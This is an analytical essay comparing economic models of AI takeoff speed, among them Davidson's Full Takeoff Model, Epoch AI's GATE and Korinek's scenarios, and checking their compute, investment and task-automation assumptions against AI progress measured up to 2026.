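| Full-automation requirement | AI takes over new tasks from | Gap from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP (lowest allowed) | 10²⁹ FLOP | 3.6 OOMs |
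| 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP (default) | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 5.3 OOMs |
| 10⁴¹ FLOP (highest allowed) | 4 × 10³² FLOP | 7.5 OOMs |

Users can also set the fraction between 40% and 80%. The lowest fraction and the lowest requirement together give a gap of about 2.6 OOMs. Davidson's aggressive gap of 1 OOM is therefore outside the recommended range, and *GATE* warns that narrower gaps can make automation too "jumpy" for the program to handle well. The simulation also runs in one-year steps. It couldn't show a five-month takeoff even if the inputs implied one, so the lack of such takeoffs in its results isn't evidence against them.

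Davidson left the trade between training and thinking time off by default, but here it is on:

capability = training compute × (extra run-time compute)^(1/m)

With the default *m* of 2, every 2 OOMs of extra run-time compute replace 1 OOM of training compute. The model allows up to 5 OOMs of extra run-time compute, which replace 2.5 OOMs of training compute, so a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP is enough for AI to perform every task. The trade lowers the training compute needed for every task by the same factor, so it doesn't narrow the gap.

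At that point, a digital worker doing the hardest tasks would use about 10²⁹ FLOP a year, ten times the model's figure for the compute available to run all the world's AI at the start of 2025. This would be so expensive that people would keep doing these tasks until AI became cheaper. "Fully automated" in this model therefore means that AI can do every task at some price, whereas Davidson's 100% mark requires enough AI copies to replace the whole workforce.

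### What automation adds to output

The production function in *GATE* treats capital differently from Davidson's. By default:

output = constant × (labour tasks)^0.65 × capital^0.35

"Labour tasks" is a CES combination of everything that people and digital workers do, with a ρ of −0.65, slightly stricter than Davidson's −0.5. But the outer formula puts no ceiling on output. With capital fixed, output would rise 20-fold if AI multiplied the work done on every task by 100, whereas Davidson's ceiling is four- to sixfold even with unlimited cognitive work.

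The effect is visible well before full automation. If AI takes over half the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them, output rises 3.1-fold with fixed capital, compared with 2.3-fold under Davidson's assumptions. The result depends heavily on ρ and on whether workers can move to the remaining tasks. The model only allows for either all workers moving at once or none moving.

| ρ | Output if workers move freely | Output if nobody can move |
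|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (easiest substitution allowed) | 14.9 times | 9.5 times |
| −0.65 (default) | 3.1 times | 2.0 times |
| −5 (hardest substitution allowed) | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |

These figures come from applying the formulas to a single moment. Over time, higher output also pays for more chips and capital, so ρ affects how fast AI improves as well as how rich the economy is.

### A planner instead of a wake-up

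Epoch AI replaces Davidson's preset investment growth and wake-up with an imaginary planner, who divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner can foresee the whole path of automation and picks the plan that gives people the most satisfaction over time, where:

satisfaction in one year = (consumption^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

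With the default η (eta) of 1.45, an extra dollar is worth 63% less to someone whose consumption has doubled. The planner also gives each year about 5% less weight than the one before. Both give the planner a reason to consume now instead of investing for a richer future.

The potential reward is nevertheless so large that the planner invests enormous sums immediately. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best level of AI investment for 2025 comes out at $25 trillion, or 23% of world output. That is 50 times the $500 billion pledged to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI could do much of that work after full automation. Bringing full automation forward by a year could then be worth up to $50 trillion, so spending $25 trillion would pay off if it saved more than about six months. (This ignores discounting and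 the falling value of extra consumption.)

What stops the planner from spending even more is the cost of expanding quickly. Chip factories take about two years to build and depend on specialised suppliers, so *GATE* makes each chip more expensive the faster the world adds them:

cost multiple = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

Here *g* is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock, *a* is the time it takes to expand without serious strain (two years by default), and χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise (4 by default). Other kinds of capital are much easier to expand:

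| Added in one year, as a share of the stock | Cost multiple for chips | Cost multiple for other capital |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 39 | 2 |

Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, so the purchases in the first row only keep the stock constant. Across the range users can select, adding 100% in a year costs from 2.3 to 156 times the normal price. Higher frictions give the planner a reason to start earlier and spread the purchases over more years.

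This mainly changes the timing of investment. In Davidson's model, the world is still underinvesting when AI starts to have large effects, so part of takeoff is investors catching up. The planner has no catching up to do, because it starts spending before AI can do any new tasks. Full automation should therefore arrive sooner, but takeoff needn't be shorter by the same amount. As with Davidson's developers who scale up early, spending before the 20% mark can't also speed up the period after it.

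Real investors don't have the planner's foresight or collect all the benefits of their spending. *GATE* has optional settings for both problems. The first makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever do all tasks. Suppose the planner gives equal probability to five curves for the share of tasks AI can do. Four flatten out at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the fifth reaches full automation. The planner initially gives full automation a 20% chance, which rises to 25% once AI passes the 30% level, to 33% after 50%, to 50% after 70%, and to certainty after 90%. Investment can grow as AI passes each level, so the investor's beliefs produce a gradual wake-up instead of a preset threshold. More of the spending then happens during takeoff, and this shortens the later part most.

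The second option makes the planner treat research as eight times less productive than it is, because the people who pay for research usually capture only part of its value. The planner then spends less on research. But spending has such a weak effect on research in this model that even an eightfold cut would slow progress in chips and algorithms by only a quarter at first.

### GATE leaves out automated research

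That weak response arises because *GATE* makes progress depend on research spending raised to the power 0.14, so a hundredfold increase in spending makes progress only 1.9 times as fast. The exponent is the product of an estimate from the chess program Stockfish (0.4) and an allowance for how little extra research labour extra money buys (0.35). If spending on software research grew at 25% a year, software efficiency would grow at about 11% a year in the long run, compared with 31% under Davidson's returns of 1.25.

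In this model, AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, which allows larger research budgets. It never takes over research tasks. If output were ten times as high and research kept the same share of it, research would go 38% faster. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, AI automation cuts the best-guess takeoff from 14 years to five, mostly because AI does research.

With GATE's default inputs, world output grows by 23% in 2027, according to the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, whose hosts were astonished by the figure. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* says that the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade as AI takes over more tasks. That decade describes when the economy grows rather than what AI can do, so it isn't a takeoff length.

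The same announcement calls some of the default predictions unrealistic, including the immediate commitment of 20% of world output. It attributes them partly to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when physical work would also require robots. But the model also holds all technology except AI constant, which makes growth slower than it could be.

*GATE* differs from Davidson's model in having a planner that invests too readily and in leaving out the main way AI could accelerate its own progress. These differences have opposite effects on takeoff speed, so a result close to Davidson's wouldn't strongly support his estimate. The models also aren't independent. *GATE* takes the idea of the compute gap and the returns to hardware research from Davidson, and both models base their requirements for full automation on Cotra's estimates. If Cotra's method is wrong,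 both have the wrong distance to full automation.

### Five years as an assumption

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, also ranks tasks by how much computation they require. In their model, machines take over the simplest tasks first and reach more complex ones as computing power grows. But Korinek and Suh choose how long this takes. Full automation never happens in their first scenario, takes 20 years in the second and takes five in the third, which they call aggressive.

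Korinek and Suh's aggressive scenario lasts five years, the same as Davidson's best-guess takeoff. They assumed that figure to find out what would follow from it, so the match isn't evidence that five years is right. Their five years also start at the beginning of the scenario, not at the 20% mark as Davidson's do.

The scenarios are more useful for studying wages. The earlier example of 100 workers and ten tasks shows why wages can first rise and then collapse. If AI only matches people at five of the tasks, output doubles, but workers earn no more than before and the owners of the AI receive the whole gain. If AI can do unlimited amounts of those five tasks, output rises eightfold and nearly all of it goes to the workers, because only their tasks are scarce.

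This lasts only while some tasks still need people. Once AI can also do the tenth task, nobody has to pay a worker more than it costs to run AI for the same job. Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse if automation becomes complete, but may keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines.

Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the capital they need for other work. This is more likely in a five-year transition than in a 20-year one, because capital has less time to grow. In the Full Takeoff Model, economic growth would also affect the speed of automation.

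### Three paths to 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, modelled three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030 (*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, 2026). They call the paths modest, substantial and extreme, and don't assign them probabilities.

Only cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of workers, are open to AI in this model. The scenarios specify how much work is within AI's reach, how often people use AI for it, and how much it helps:

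| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work actually involves AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of work that AI does or helps with, which is 4%, 12% and 30%. A short formula then gives the approximate rise in total factor productivity:

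productivity gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of work done with AI × gain on that work (in logarithms)

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. Output rises by 8.3%, which is more than that, because AI makes capital more profitable and so attracts more of it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the economy accumulates 3% more capital for every 1% increase in its rental price. This is a third way to treat investment, without a wake-up or a planner. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is eventually 56% larger than it would be without AI.

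Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, and searching outside their own group of occupations is much less effective than searching within it. This produces unemployment, which the other models leave out.

| Result in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
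| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Labour's share falls so far in the extreme scenario because automation moves 27% of labour's tasks to capital (90% of the 30% done with AI). That alone would cut the share from 60% to about 44%, and the model's other effects nearly cancel out. Total pay in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income. Electricians and builders gain while office workers lose, because AI makes physical work relatively scarce.

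Even the extreme path doesn't reach full automation by 2030. Dividing its figures by the cognitive share of employment gives the share of cognitive work within AI's reach, which grows from 22% in mid-2026 to 80% at the start of 2030. This resembles most of a takeoff in three and a half years, but the path is an assumption, and "within reach" is a looser standard than Davidson's. The 2026 figure comes from records of what people use Claude for, and it gives half weight to tasks where AI only assists.

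The model also has almost no feedback from AI to research. Research gets a share of national output, so the extreme scenario's richer economy spends about a third more on it. By 2030, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because the extra research takes decades to have its full effect. More importantly, new ideas in the model don't make AI better at doing tasks. Korinek and colleagues say any gains from AI improving itself are "hard-coded" into the productivity figures they assume. They think their estimate of AI's effect on innovation is probably a lower bound.

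To compare the scenarios with public opinion, they surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median answers were that AI could do 44% of all work by 2030, close to the extreme scenario, but that only about half of AI use would replace workers, as in the modest scenario. Putting these answers into the model gave results close to the substantial scenario. Fast and slow inputs partly offset each other, as in Davidson's random draws.

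The three paths differ by only a few tenths of a percent of output up to mid-2026, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027. An economy that still looks normal in 2026 is therefore consistent with any of them.

### What each model assumes and derives

| Model | Order in which AI takes over tasks | Investment | AI's effect on research | Meaning of fast and slow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
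| Full Takeoff Model | By training compute | Preset growth rates, higher after wake-up | AI takes over research tasks | All inputs at values that shorten or lengthen takeoff | 0.4, 5 and 27 years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
| *GATE* | By training compute, with thinking time as a partial substitute | A planner chooses it, subject to the cost of rapid expansion | Only through larger research budgets | Whatever inputs the user selects | 23% growth in 2027 by default, with gains spread over about a decade |
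| Korinek and Suh | By computational complexity | Doesn't affect the date of full automation | Doesn't affect the date of full automation | Full automation in 5 years, in 20 or never, by assumption | Wages collapse if automation becomes complete |
| Korinek and colleagues | Cognitive work only, with the share in reach set for each year | Rises with the return on capital | Small, through research budgets | Three assumed paths for AI up to 2030 | Output 1.6%, 8.3% or 32.4% higher in 2030 |

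## How well have the settings matched AI progress since 2023?

Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and investment have all grown faster since 2023 than in the best-guess setting, so training runs are years ahead of Davidson's schedule for effective compute. The length of takeoff is still uncertain, because nobody has measured the compute gap or the share of tasks that AI can already do.

### Training compute and algorithms

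*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an early 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, compares the Full Takeoff Model's original inputs with later measurements. In the model's interactive version, effective compute initially grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's measurements implied about 12-fold growth, because each year the largest training runs used four to five times as much physical computation and algorithms became about three times as efficient.

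In orders of magnitude (OOMs), 2.5-fold growth is 0.4 a year and 12-fold growth is 1.08, so training runs have been approaching the compute needed for full automation about 2.7 times as fast as the model assumed. The post says five times as fast because it compares the annual multiples. Davidson's slides had put growth over the previous decade at about 1 OOM a year. That trend has continued, and his inputs were too low because he expected it to slow down.

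The figures for physical computation are fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts growth at 4.6-fold a year and lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is over 30 times the compute used to train PaLM, the largest public run in July 2022. The original inputs would have allowed only about a sevenfold increase between those dates.

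Estimates of algorithmic progress are much less certain. The LessWrong post gives Davidson's original rate as 30% a year, which doubles efficiency roughly every two and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a range of estimates that includes threefold and sixfold growth a year. Efficiency doubles every seven and a half months at the threefold rate and every four and a half months at the sixfold rate. Epoch AI had few data points and couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. Some of the gains may also come from tuning one model in ways that don't help the next.

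Fast software progress can come from high returns to research or from fast growth in research inputs, so it isn't evidence for the aggressive setting's high returns. Efficiency could triple every year with returns of 5 and inputs growing 25% a year (1.25^5 ≈ 3), or with returns of 1.25 and inputs growing 2.4-fold a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). The post uses the second explanation and leaves Davidson's returns unchanged. Rapid hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024 supports that choice. The difference matters for takeoff because high returns would make AI researchers more productive too, while fast hiring would not.

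### Did investors wake up early?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta made capital investments of about $410 billion in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. The planned 77% increase is equivalent to a continuous growth rate of 57% a year. Davidson's best guess for annual growth in spending on AI computation after wake-up was 22%, and he would have been surprised by more than 40%. The difference is large, although the comparison is loose because the companies' budgets also cover buildings and non-AI computing.

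In the model, this kind of growth begins when AI can readily automate 6% of all tasks and about 20% of AI research tasks. AI companies earn far less than the $3 trillion a year that 6% of tasks is worth. Investors seem to have responded early, based on what they expect AI to do.

Wake-up has happened if we judge by how fast spending is growing. But Davidson also expected investment to reach trillions of dollars a year across the whole supply chain, and *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* argued in early 2025 that hundreds of billions, mostly for AI chips, fell short of that. The 2026 budgets are closer but still don't reach it. The trigger may also have come early only in terms of revenue, because we don't know whether AI could already do 6% of tasks.

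An early wake-up makes takeoff start sooner, but it also uses up some of the spending growth that would have shortened it. Under Epoch AI's median projection, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion by 2030. After that, shortages of power and chips limit investment growth to 20% a year. If takeoff is still under way in the 2030s, rising investment may therefore speed it up much less than recent trends suggest.

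The share of chips going to the largest run still has room to grow. In a comment under the LessWrong post, its author cites Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024. If those figures are right, one run used about 6% of a year's budget. Spending the whole budget on that run would have made it about 17 times larger, enough to cross a gap of 1 OOM, but would have left OpenAI no computing power for experiments or customers.

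Faster growth in total chip spending matters less. In the post's updated model, raising annual growth in semiconductor spending after wake-up from 19% to 40% saved only about four months.

### What revenue says about the share of tasks

Davidson's 2023 method estimates AI's share of tasks by comparing the size of the AI market with $500 billion a year, the value of 1% of tasks. In 2026 it still gives a share of less than 1%. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue range from over $40 billion in August to an unconfirmed $70 billion in late September. These reports put the two companies' combined revenue at $105 billion to $135 billion a year, about a quarter of the $500 billion.

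But this measures only what customers have bought, while Davidson's definition counts what AI could do if organisations had a year to adopt it. If revenue grows fivefold a year and lags capability by a year, $105 billion of sales today would correspond to about $525 billion of work that AI could readily do, or just over 1%. Revenue also understates the value of the work when prices are low. A company that charges $10 for work that used to cost $100 in wages reports only a tenth of the work's value in Davidson's accounting.

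The growth in AI revenue is more informative than its current level. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing tenfold each year into the $10 billion range, and its programming agent Claude Code passed $2.5 billion nine months after release. If tenfold annual growth continued from $65 billion, Anthropic alone would pass $500 billion around the middle of 2027. The extrapolation is fragile, but it shows that revenue could look negligible and then pass Davidson's 1% mark within a year.

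Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could do 22% of cognitive work by mid-2026, compared with under 1% by Davidson's stricter standard. The difference matters because the lower figure implies that takeoff is a long way off, while the higher one implies that it may have begun.

### The crunch-time update

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts the faster growth rates into Davidson's model. It then lowers the full-automation requirement to fit a guess that late-2024 systems, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, with 2.5% as the central value.

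The main evidence was METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. The best models of late 2024 scored about as well on these as human researchers when both had around four hours, and at about a tenth of the cost. People gained much more from extra time, though, and a benchmark doesn't show how much of a researcher's pay goes on problems like these. The post also suggests that researchers earning $500,000 a year would pay at least $500 a month, about 1% of their salary, for AI help with their core tasks. That seems likely, but it is a low bar, and researchers could pay for this help while still doing the tasks themselves.

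The post estimates that these systems took about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute to train. The estimates for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rely on model sizes guessed from what customers paid to use them. Davidson's curve puts 6 orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% of tasks, so if 10²⁷ FLOP corresponds to 2.5% of tasks, reaching 100% would require about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

| Change to the best-guess inputs | Year of full automation |
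|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Lower full-automation requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

(*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also gives 2040 as the model's original date. Davidson's comparison with Bio Anchors gave 2044 for the same requirement.)

The lower requirement brings the date forward by more than the faster growth does, even though it has much weaker evidence behind it. The post then works out three scenarios in spreadsheets, mostly without the simulation's feedback from AI to research:

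| Input | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks automatable in 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Distance from 1% to 100% of tasks | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Yearly growth in training compute | Stays at about 4-fold | Slows to 2.5-fold by 2029 | Slows to 1.5-fold by the early 2030s |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Stays at about 3-fold | About 3-fold, slowing later | 1.5-fold |
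| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–8 | 2035 |

These scenarios differ from Davidson's settings in more than their dates. Davidson holds the requirement for full automation fixed, whereas the post holds fixed what AI can do today. In the post, a narrower gap therefore lowers the requirement and brings full automation closer, so "aggressive" means early as well as fast.

The updates change the date of takeoff far more than its length. The period between 20% and 100% automation, which the post calls "crunch time", starts in 2026 instead of 2036 but lasts two to three years instead of four. In both versions, the gap between those two levels of automation is about the same size, and AI does much of the work needed to cross it.

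### Checking the aggressive date

AI had not reached full automation by early October 2026, and judging by Anthropic's and OpenAI's own figures, it is very unlikely to do so by the end of the year. Anthropic reported in September that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still set its priorities. OpenAI's target date for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

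*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* also listed signs that would support the aggressive scenario, which are easier to check than a task share:

- **Benchmarks.** AI would beat researchers on, or get nearly full marks on, almost every cognitive benchmark from 2024 or earlier by about the end of 2025, including the first three levels of the FrontierMath test. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that a model had solved nearly all of the fourth level, which is harder and was added later.
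- **Research papers.** Mathematics and computer science papers done mostly by AI would follow soon after. OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026, with a warning that those without formal proofs could contain errors.
- **Revenue.** The leading companies' revenue would grow at least tenfold during 2025. Anthropic's did, but OpenAI's grew from $6 billion to just over $20 billion.

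Two of the three signs, or something close to them, have appeared, though probably months later than the scenario required. Full automation hasn't followed. Either AI can get very good at benchmarks and mathematics while much of research remains out of its reach, which favours a wider gap, or the scenario had the order of events right but the dates wrong by a year or two, which favours a narrower one.

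In the central scenario, 10% of AI research tasks are automatable by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 100% by the end of 2028. Nothing public contradicts this so far. However, the scenario underestimated spending. In it, companies train the best models of 2027 in data centres costing about $10 billion, but Epoch AI noted in May 2025 that clusters on that scale were already under construction.

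### Kokotajlo's run

When the model came out in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo ran it with a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a gap of 2 orders of magnitude and software returns of 2.5. The figure for returns is the estimate from computer vision before Davidson halved it, and the gap follows Davidson's advice to use a narrow one when the requirement is low. In this simulation, AI could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028.

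His 2024 figure is within the LessWrong post's range of 1% to 10%. It also fits the compute estimates. With his inputs, AI reaches 1% of tasks at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 20% at 3 × 10²⁷. The post's estimate of 10²⁷ for late 2024 is about halfway between them on a log scale.

Kokotajlo's run gives 32% for 2026, close to Anthropic's figure of 26% for the research that Claude leads, but the match depends on slow growth in compute offsetting a low requirement. If effective compute kept growing at the measured rate of 12-fold a year after 2024, it would reach about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2026. That is almost half of Kokotajlo's requirement, so on his curve AI should by then be able to do most tasks. Keeping the share near a third with that growth means raising the requirement, widening the gap or both.

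Kokotajlo's main change was to replace the compute requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP that Davidson had taken from Cotra. Scott Alexander's retrospective on Bio Anchors (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026) credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom but says her central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher, arguing that the compute requirement is the hard part of the forecast and that she got it seriously wrong. She may have, but the true requirement is still unknown because no one has trained an AI that can do every cognitive task. The strength of the evidence against 10³⁶ FLOP depends on the strength of the evidence that AI can already do a substantial share of tasks.

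### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic's 26% is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led" in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It isn't the share of tasks in Davidson's sense, because Claude works under human supervision and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also describes the work Anthropic does now, whereas Davidson weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020.

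That last difference can be large. Suppose a team does 100 pieces of research work, and AI then becomes cheap enough to run 35 extra analyses that nobody would have paid a person to do. AI now leads 35 of 135 pieces of work, or 26%, without taking over any of the original 100. Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026 has the same problem, since programmers can ask for far more code than they would have written themselves.

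Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress, which is consistent with AI doing a quarter of the research. By Davidson's formulas, automating 26% of research tasks multiplies research output by between 1.35 and about 2.5 (1.35³). A gain near the lower end would be less than a doubling even if 26% were the true share of tasks automated, and a shortage of compute for experiments would reduce it further. But the finding is evidence against AI having automated more than half of research tasks, because the minimum gain would then be over twofold.

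METR's time horizons are the best-known independent measure, and the AI Futures Project considers them the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI completes half the time. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, warns in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that it isn't how long AI can work independently, and that the error has usually been about a factor of two in each direction. Time horizons don't give a task share either. To convert them, we would need to know how much people earn from tasks of each length and how often an employer can accept failure.

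### Why faster inputs don't confirm the aggressive setting

Measured growth of 1.08 OOMs a year is almost the same as the 1.1 in Davidson's aggressive run without AI automation. At that rate, a 1-OOM gap takes 11 months to cross, a 4-OOM gap 3.7 years and an 8-OOM gap 7.4 years. The conservative setting's 0.17 OOMs a year now looks much too slow, at least until power and chips run short. But fast growth produces a takeoff of a few months only if the gap is narrow, and the growth figures don't show how wide it is.

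The share of tasks AI can do now would help, though not in the way one might expect. Take the rough figure of 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP for the end of 2026 and look it up on the curve for each set of inputs:

| Inputs | Requirement | Gap | 20% mark | AI's position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, aggressive | 10³⁶ FLOP | 1 OOM | 10³⁵ FLOP | Far below 1% |
| Davidson, best-guess | 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 10³² FLOP | Just under 1% |
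| Davidson, conservative | 10³⁶ FLOP | 8 OOMs | 10²⁸ FLOP | Somewhat over 20% |
| Crunch-time update, central | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Somewhat over 20% |
| Kokotajlo | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 OOMs | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Most tasks |

(These positions use algorithms of 2022 as the baseline, as the interactive model does. Measuring from 2020 would raise the compute figure by up to an OOM and put the best-guess setting at about 1%.)

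If AI can already do a fifth of tasks, then with Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, the conservative setting fits best and the aggressive one fits worst, because AI that is useful so far below the requirement implies a wide gap. A short takeoff would then be possible only with a lower requirement, like those used by Kokotajlo and the LessWrong post. If the revenue figures are more accurate and AI can do less than 1% of tasks, the best-guess setting still fits, and takeoff hasn't started.

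Measuring the share of tasks AI can do at two dates would tell us more than measuring it once. Suppose the share was 2.5% in late 2024, and effective compute has grown by 2.2 OOMs since then. If the share is now 5%, it has doubled once, and at the same rate going from 20% to 100% would take 5 OOMs. If it is now 10%, that increase would take 2.5 OOMs, and if it is 25%, only 1.5. At the measured pace of compute growth, and before counting any help from AI, this would take 4.6, 2.3 or 1.4 years respectively. Anthropic's figures for February and August 2026 are an example of repeated measurement, but this test would need a fixed list of tasks, weighted by pay, and would have to count only the work that no longer needs a person.
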